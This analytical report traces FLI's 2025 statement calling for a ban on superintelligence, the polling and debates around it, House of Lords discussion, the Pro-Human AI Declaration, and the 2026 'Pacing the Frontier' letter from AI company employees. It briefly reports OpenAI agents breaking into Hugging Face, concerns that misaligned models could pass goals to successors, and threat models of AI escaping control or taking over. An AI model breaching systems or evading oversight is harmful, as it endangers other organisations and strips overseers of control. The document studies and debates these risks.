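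### From a timed pause to a conditional ban

FLI does not seem to have explained in detail why it no longer asked for a six-month pause, but the history of the pause letter suggests two reasons. By October 2025 all the leading labs had gone far beyond GPT-4, so a limit set at that level was useless. A timed pause also ends whether or not anyone has learned how to make the next model safe, while a conditional prohibition stays in force until someone makes the case for lifting it. Max Tegmark was already calling for a conditional halt by September 2023.

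The new request was also narrower. FLI presented the statement as an alternative to slowing AI down in its launch press release, which its website now dates to March 2026. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) says the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education. Anthony Aguirre of FLI also complained that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", a democratic argument that probably explains the second condition.

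The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but signed this statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that opponents have spent years using the pause letter to mock anyone who worries about future AI. He places the new statement between the pause letter and the 2023 CAIS statement, because it asks for more than the CAIS statement but would not stop ordinary AI development. He also points out that many of the new statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a sensible version of the ban would stop very little in that time.

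### The signatories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the statement with about 700 signatories and opened it to the public. The total passed 15,000 that day and had reached almost 65,000 by the time of FLI's next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The campaign group PauseAI later reported more than 110,000. FLI now counts 134,015, over four times as many as for the pause letter.

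Ekō, an organisation that runs online petitions, had collected 5,000 of these signatures when the total stood at 71,390. On the first day, a forum user, plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, suspected that Ekō checked names less strictly than FLI did. Even if it did, discounting that 7% would not change the total much. The small share of prominent signatories is a more important qualification. A British peer put their number at 800 in January 2026, fewer than one in 150 of the current total.

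Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the other famous names came from outside science:

- **Politics and the military:** Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and seven former members of Congress from both parties
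- **Religion:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
- **Business and entertainment:** Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the actor Stephen Fry

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter about AI safety. The launch list included five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led a peace prize-winning campaign against nuclear weapons.

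Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the CAIS statement, but FLI does not name any of them as signatories of the superintelligence statement. Nor does it name Yann LeCun or Elon Musk, although Musk signed the pause letter. The lab chiefs had an obvious reason not to sign, since their companies were trying to build what the statement would prohibit. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI did sign, as he had the Beijing red lines, but his company was behind the leaders and would lose less from a worldwide halt than OpenAI would.

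The scientists' signatures were evidence about whether engineers could control superintelligence, whereas Bannon's and Prince Harry's showed only that they didn't want it. The first condition also gives scientists a formal role in deciding when the ban should end. The other signatories reached people who would never read a letter from computer scientists, and showed politicians that they could support a ban without siding with one party.

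This reach drew attention away from the scientists. Transformer specialises in AI policy, yet its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, mentions no AI researcher. (Transformer discloses that FLI gives money to its publisher.) Readers also learn less about what the field thinks from this list than from the CAIS list, because the people with relevant knowledge are harder to pick out.

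### What Americans told pollsters

FLI published a poll with the statement. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights three results:

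- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

The 64% combines two groups. Transformer reports that 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, while 34% would accept it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Both groups oppose building it now. Only the second group's view resembles the statement's, and neither answer mentioned public buy-in.

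Tegmark overstated the results when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% is everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", including people who were unsure and most of the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classes as accepting the development of superhuman AI under current conditions. The 73% also needs careful interpretation, because respondents could support several approaches at once. The third most popular was regulation "like software", which governments rarely check before its release.

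The pollsters gave respondents a reasonably balanced summary of the debate, saying that proponents expected enormous benefits from superhuman AI and critics warned of extreme risks. But they also said that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, which probably made the question seem more urgent.

Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI worried more about it. For example, 79% of those with high knowledge scores considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. However, respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who is worried about AI is more likely to give those answers, so the scoring may account for part of the difference.

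In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with a sentence very close to the statement. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. But FLI had written the sentence and, as in the polls on the CAIS statement, respondents were shown no alternative to it.

No independent pollster seems to have tested the statement's wording. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports the closest earlier result, but the poll was done for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules. In that poll, 63% supported regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16% opposed it and 21% were unsure. Gallup asked a broader question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety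 and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

Other surveys also find public support for regulating AI. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties backed five proposed rules, even though respondents found the argument that regulation harms innovation fairly persuasive. Most Americans very probably want tighter regulation of AI, but it is much less certain that 64% would still support a prohibition after hearing a good case against it.

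### A ban, or a demand for proof

Russell, who signed, described the proposal in the press release as requiring adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this reading, governments would treat superintelligence like a new medicine, as Tegmark had proposed for AI in 2023.

The comparison fits the first condition quite well. But a drug company knows what trials it has to run, whereas nobody yet knows what evidence would show that people could control a superintelligence. Until researchers find out, Russell's requirement would have the same effect as a ban. Drug regulators also don't ask whether the public wants a medicine, so his reading leaves out the second condition.

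Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the most detailed case against the statement when he debated Tegmark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He first objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would probably cover systems people want. He imagined one that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and writes code and reasons about law better than anyone. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doubts that it would pose the dangers Tegmark fears. The definition already varies between FLI's own documents. The preamble refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most", which could cover the system Ball described.

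Ball's second objection was that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, so someone has to build at least large parts of one and test them under tight restrictions. If the law let only an approved group do this, he argued, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Mowshowitz would prohibit only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This would allow most research, but an official would still have to estimate that chance before each large experiment, and Ball and Tegmark would estimate it very differently.

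Tegmark replied that a law would not have to define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or escaping human control, and require companies to convince independent experts that a system would not cause them. He gave the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born without limbs. A rule against only that harm would miss a drug that damaged kidneys, so regulators ask companies to look for all side effects.

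He wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States because the Food and Drug Administration had not approved the drug, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed that he wanted something much like the licensing of other technologies. Licensing answers the complaint about definitions, but the signatories asked for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus and public consent. Under licensing, a regulator could approve a superintelligent system without either, as soon as its maker satisfied a panel of experts.

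Ball also doubted that a company could prove that something will never happen. Aviation regulators check a plane's parts and how its makers manage risk, but don't ask for proof that it will never crash. Tegmark answered that regulators can ask how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails. This works for planes because engineers can count failures. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 flights, they need about 3,000 flights without a failure. Nobody could collect such figures for a superintelligence escaping control, because people might not recover from the first escape. A safety case would therefore have to rely on an understanding of how the system works, which researchers don't yet have.

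### Whether a goal needs a plan

Ball had first called the statement counterproductive and silly on social media. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed his criticism and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. The writer Scott Alexander defended stating a goal before working out how to reach it, arguing that people can write specific plans once they know that many others share the goal. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply.

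Both sides have a point. Many reforms began as simple demands, but unlike the CAIS signatories in 2023, who named only a goal, FLI's signatories named a policy, so it is fair to ask them how it would work. Ball said that the exception for proven safety worried him, and that he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI included the exception to win over people like Ball.

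Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues instead that a ban would leave humanity undefended, because a friendly superintelligence could find and stop dangerous AI systems. This assumes that someone knows how to build a friendly superintelligence. If scientists broadly agreed that someone did, the first condition for lifting the ban would already be met.

### Who would decide

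The statement does not specify how broad a consensus has to be. Suppose that 80 of 100 leading researchers believe a project is safe and 20 believe it could kill everyone. Under the 90% standard FLI used at Asilomar in 2017, the ban would stay. The biologists who lifted their halt in 1975 without unanimity might have let the project go ahead.

Tegmark wants to consult experts with no money at stake, which would rule out company employees. This would protect the decision from commercial pressure, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the system best. The UN's scientific panel on AI could assess the evidence, but nobody has given it the power to lift a ban.

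Public buy-in is even less clear. The signatories do not say whether they mean the public of one country or of the whole world, or whether a poll would be enough. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and probably very few have. The signatories would answer that people could learn from early accidents with fire and phones, but might not get that chance with superintelligence.

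The Warnock committee is a useful British precedent. It proposed a 14-day limit for experiments on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath described the committee in a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026. He credited the comparison to another peer, Baroness Harding, who believed that the committee had also settled the public's concerns and so helped British research (Hansard, 2026). A similar commission could turn the two conditions into a procedure. But deciding whether a machine is controllable is much harder than counting days, and one country's commission could not bind other countries.

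### Checking compliance, and countries that refuse

Several peers in the same debate thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. Lord Markham argued that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and huge facilities, and that AI needs fewer resources and is easier to hide. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko also concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable.

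Markham's argument applies less to the most advanced systems, which need data centres too large to hide easily. But inspectors would have trouble telling what a data centre is doing, because companies train ordinary models on the same chips. Testing a finished model for superintelligence would come too late to prevent its development. So an agreement would probably have to limit computing power as a stand-in for capability. It would stop some harmless models, as Ball fears, and would need stricter limits as methods improved. Researchers who favour a prohibition have drafted an international agreement along these lines, and accept that it might delay superintelligence for decades.

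Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not join while Trump was president. Markham worried about what would happen if others stopped anyway, because he believed the first to build superintelligence would win everything. He feared North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first more than he feared the West doing so. Al-Qaeda is a poor example given the cost of training, but the worry makes sense if applied to China or the United States.

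A country that stopped on its own would be taking a serious risk if the winner of the race could control the superintelligence it built, but coming first would bring no benefit if the winner couldn't. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology signed the statement because, he argued, neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it demonstrably cannot control. Governments don't know whether the winner would have control, which makes them reluctant to stop first. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who also signed, admitted that a ban by only one country would carry competitive risks.

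Supporters in the Lords pointed to treaties made during the Cold War. Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, although he said that all had signed within two years. The treaty is also an imperfect model for a ban on superintelligence, because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. Signatories who want controllable AI tools are in effect proposing a substitute, but companies that expect enormous profits from superintelligence may not accept those tools instead.

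### Parliaments and companies in 2026

The clearest traces of the statement are in the House of Lords, which discussed the subject four times in less than four weeks:

- **8 January:** Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. Hansard (2026) shows that he based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service.
- **26 January:** the government answered in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that people still disagreed about the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it.
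- **29 January:** Hunt asked for proposals for an international moratorium.
- **3 February:** Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. According to Hansard (2026), the minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

About half of the ten peers who spoke before the minister did on 29 January wanted a moratorium or a prohibition. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee cited the FLI statement's 800 prominent supporters and more than 100,000 others, and urged the government to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Clement-Jones also used the statement's two conditions, but attributed them to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he had joined. That call's organisers had not defined its red lines, so he was probably confusing the two texts.

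The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not accept the proposal. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and said that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her response as a dismissal. The statement was cited in Parliament but did not change government policy. It was also one of several influences. Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its help, and more than 100 British parliamentarians were backing ControlAI's own campaign.

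The statement's effect in the United States is harder to find. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in the spring of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* By September Sanders was backing a pause bill that included a ban on superintelligence similar to the one FLI had requested. The statement may have contributed, but no document shows that it did. The White House was hostile from the start. Transformer noted at the launch that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

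No frontier lab is known to have given up its plans because of the statement. Hassabis came closest to supporting a halt. Hunt and Foster both told the Lords that, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said he would favour a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. By their account, he did not mention FLI's text. His offer commits Google DeepMind to nothing until everyone else accepts, but it does confirm that the disagreement is partly about who has to stop first.

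### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI next tried to turn the coalition into a movement. Representatives of faith groups, trade unions and political organisations met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, and published a declaration on 4 March. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles on human control, concentration of power, childhood and family, personal liberty, and the responsibility of companies, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. For example, the signatories want chatbots tested for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, clear labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

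The declaration repeats the prohibition on superintelligence and both conditions for lifting it, with a small change. The October statement required scientists to agree that development "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires agreement that it "can be done" safely. The new wording is easier to satisfy because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without trusting a particular company to use it. However, another principle in the declaration forbids designing AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and sets no condition for lifting that rule.

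The endorsing organisations included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of trade unions), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed the call. The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has since displayed others, such as Ekō and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The full list is less impressive than these names suggest because it includes many tiny businesses and several duplicates.

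Endorsers had to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union might care mainly about children and chatbots, so its endorsement is weak evidence that its members want to ban superintelligence. But a coalition that has agreed on 33 principles can work together on the easier ones. In the same month, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from companion chatbots, a much more modest aim than stopping superintelligence.

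By March 2026, scientists' names had become a less central part of a much larger FLI campaign. FLI's October press release had opened with Bengio and Hinton. In March, Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) named Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and several religious leaders before Bengio and Russell, whom it listed among "AI thought leaders". FLI was also trying to persuade voters directly, and announced up to $8 million of advertising in five states.

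## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter by AI company employees, July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about the speed of AI development, came out on 28 July, nine months after FLI's superintelligence statement. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked for much less than a prohibition.

### Why automated AI research worries the people doing it

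AI researchers think of a change to a model, write code to test it, run an experiment and use the result to choose the next change. AI systems now do part of this work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI takes over the rest of the cycle, each model could help build a better successor sooner.

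If people need 12 months to build one generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and all later generations arrive within two years of the start. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, because researchers have used up the easy ideas, every generation still takes 12 months. Experiments could also limit the acceleration. If a fifth of the work consists of waiting for computers, and AI can't shorten the wait, research can never go more than five times as fast. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, and the signatories admit that the acceleration is "hard to predict".

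They also worry about control. People would have less time to check each generation, and AI would have written more of the code they were checking. A model that pursued goals its developers had not intended might pass those goals on to its successor. David Krueger, who had proposed the CAIS statement, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that it would be "insane" to fully hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned, meaning one whose goals may differ from its developers' goals.

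### What the employees asked for

The letter has three short paragraphs. The signatories say that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

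The employees want governments to be able to slow AI research, but leave open whether anyone should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The employees want to prepare a way to slow down first, whereas the people who signed FLI's 2023 pause letter wanted the labs to stop first and use the time to write the rules.

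The signatories did not say what the tools would be. At a minimum, governments would need an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving, a way for outsiders to check what companies are doing, and a limit that applies to all of them. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even when it knows that its rivals have slowed, so an agreement would need penalties as well as a way to check compliance. If the companies would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, a way to check compliance might be enough.

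### How the wording widened the list

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks three choices made the long list of signatories possible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he points out that the signatories asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the outcome could be (the letter does not use the word "extinction").

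This approach attracted signatories such as Dean Ball, who had attacked FLI's superintelligence statement in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Ball explained that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow down, but that failing to plan how to do it "would be negligent". His colleague Leo Gao signed the same text and commented, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

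The list of names doesn't show how many signatories agree with Gao and how many with Ball. The letter's website helps by publishing signatories' personal comments, a feature that might have helped Bruce Schneier in 2023, but only 76 people had commented when the list had 1,171 names. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about the danger to human survival, though he thought the text was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories.

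Much of the press missed the distinction. A CNN report, carried in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline, and ACS's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* described the signatories as begging for a slowdown. Within a day, Ball and others who had taken care not to ask for a slowdown had their names attached to a call for one.

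### Who organised it and who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for its private messages about a California AI bill.

The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is listed first. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that Microsoft and Mistral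 staff also signed. Altman is not among the prominent names, and Mowshowitz thought Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list saved on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir, has 1,134 names. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and ACS reported more than 1,250. Some signatories on the launch list are not scientists, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. They may know their companies well but are no better than outsiders at forecasting AI research.

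The table combines the launch list's figure for Meta with counts that Mowshowitz quotes from Andrew Trask, who took his staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Declined to comment |

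These shares are rough. The Google figure, for example, seems to compare signatures from the whole company with the staff of Google DeepMind. The shares also count people who had only hours to sign and whose jobs may have nothing to do with research, so they don't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagreed. Mowshowitz thinks the share among the best-known researchers was much higher than the overall 4%.

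### Company approval and what it does to a signature

All four current OpenAI employees who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024 withheld their names, whereas 867 people put theirs on the launch list of "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Shortly before the 2024 letter came out, OpenAI had promised to stop enforcing its ban on criticism, so that promise does not explain the difference. The new letter was much safer to sign because it criticized no employer and revealed nothing confidential, and some of the signatories' own bosses had signed it. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, so its employees were largely repeating company policy.

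The remaining 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. They include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the letter. Some may have feared their managers despite the endorsement, and others may simply have wanted to avoid reporters or abuse online. (One OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", gave his real name and said the organisers had thought his pseudonym was cooler.)

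The companies' approval makes each signature weaker evidence of conviction, because signing no longer involved much risk and may even have pleased a manager. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and lower at Google, which had said nothing. This difference could mean that approval led people to sign, or equally that Anthropic hires people who are already worried.

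On one point, though, the companies' approval strengthens the testimony. The signatories claimed that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Outsiders cannot check what a company believes, and employees might be wrong about their employer. By endorsing the letter, two of the companies in effect confirmed the claim. OpenAI added that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI development, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools for doing so. Confirming the claim was not entirely against the companies' interest, since investors may like to hear that a company is about to automate its most expensive work.

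The endorsements also required no action from the companies that summer, because the employees had not asked for any. Schulman noticed this gap and wrote in his comment that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved."

Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group OpenAI had also subpoenaed, still told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously. Some signatories soon wanted to go further than the letter. Jacob Coxon signed at launch, and six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had also signed at launch. Her signature is unlikely to have been the reason for her dismissal, since OpenAI had endorsed the letter.

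### The incident of the week before

On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter did not mention the break-in, but almost every news report about the letter did. The break-in gave journalists a reason to cover the letter and probably gave some employees a reason to sign it. Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused some of its own training because of it.

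The idea of pacing predated the break-in, as Anthropic's June announcement shows, but without the break-in a letter this cautious might have gone almost unnoticed. The companies also had other ways to reach officials. The day after the launch, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had already discussed with the White House the need to pace AI. If the administration had later adopted the idea, it would have been hard to know whether the 1,100 employees or Altman had persuaded it.

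### September's essay and the replies to it

On 4 September the legislators who led the drafting of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI appealed directly to the labs in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The wording suggests that legislators had adopted the employees' phrase, but it does not show that the employees had changed anyone's mind.

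On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In July he had signed a request for the means to slow down, and now he wanted companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted this because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

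He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements.
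- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman replied that he agreed, that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and that it would also admit such evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he did not expect research itself to slow and suggested instead that companies withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had accepted the whole plan.

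The essay's title shares a phrase with the July letter's, and its author signed the letter, so some connection is likely. But reports of Amodei's reasons mention acceleration and the incident, not the letter. His company had already called in June for a way to pause, so he did not need his staff to suggest it.

Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese reaction was equally negative. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had made himself an easy target for this criticism because he also wanted to hold China back with tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, even though his third step needs China's cooperation.

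### The dialogue, the paper and the accord

Three more events followed in the last week of September. No official or participant is known to have credited the employees with any of them, so none passes the test applied to the 2023 letters.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence, Reuters reported. This is the closest match to the employees' request, since it is international and has US government support. But the two governments agreed only to talk, not to develop tools for controlling the pace of research, and after the summer's attacks they had their own reasons to want a way to handle incidents.

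On 28 September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others published a paper on automated AI research. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper has more than 20 authors and cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark had also signed the July letter, which raised the same concern. The paper gave readers an argument they could examine, which the letter could not.

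A day later Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Outside auditing is closer to Amodei's first step than to anything in the employees' letter. The accord does not limit the pace of development, and Trump vowed that same day never to "stifle" AI.

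### The critics' case

The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the people winning the race decide how to run it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that regulation should not depend on Amodei, even if Amodei means what he says.

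This objection is stronger against the essay than against the letter, because the employees asked the government to act. But OpenAI helped write their request, and a company that helps choose the tools used to control it may prefer weak ones. The obvious remedy is for independent researchers and officials to design the tools, with the companies supplying information.

The government that would hold these tools might also misuse them. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent the two months before the letter restricting some frontier models and releasing others "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks. A president who could slow research might use that power against a company he disliked. The employees asked for governance tools as well as technical ones. Governance tools could include protection against such abuse, but the employees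 did not mention it.

Others doubt the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI had just paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals. That was a short pause to deal with a specific failure, and staying behind for a year would be much harder. Still, the pause shows that executives under "intense competitive pressure" have more choice than the signatories' wording implies.

The most common objection in Washington is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, answers that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. He argues that if companies limited the computing power they use for research and kept running their existing models, the country would give up some of its research lead but keep its larger advantage in computing power. This seems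 right if chips continue to matter most. Pacing would be riskier if a Chinese lab automated its research first and learned to do far more with the chips it had. Parrack's summary of how the calls for pacing arose mentions the summer's incidents and the technology leaders but not the employees.

Critics at the other extreme think pacing does far too little. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, slower progress only postpones the problem, unless researchers use the time to solve it. The employees' wording is compatible with this view, since a government with the means to slow AI research could also stop it.

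### From October to December 2026

In November the evaluation group METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people brought their forecasts forward after reading it. Daniel Kokotajlo now expected runaway improvement in 2027, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought people were overreacting, partly because they had underreacted before. These forecasters now considered the employees' warning more urgent, but the evidence came from METR's measurements, not from the number of people who had signed the letter.

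OpenAI then suggested one of the missing tools. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it published the perplexity of its models over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a faster fall from one model to the next would be a sign that progress was accelerating. The figures are for base models, so they would miss improvements from the later training that teaches models to do tasks. Companies would also have to test on the same text for a comparison to mean much. Despite these limits, this was a concrete contribution to the tools OpenAI had said in July it hoped to help develop.

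Both companies also took steps towards outside supervision. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI was letting in "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which suggests less access than Altman had promised in September.

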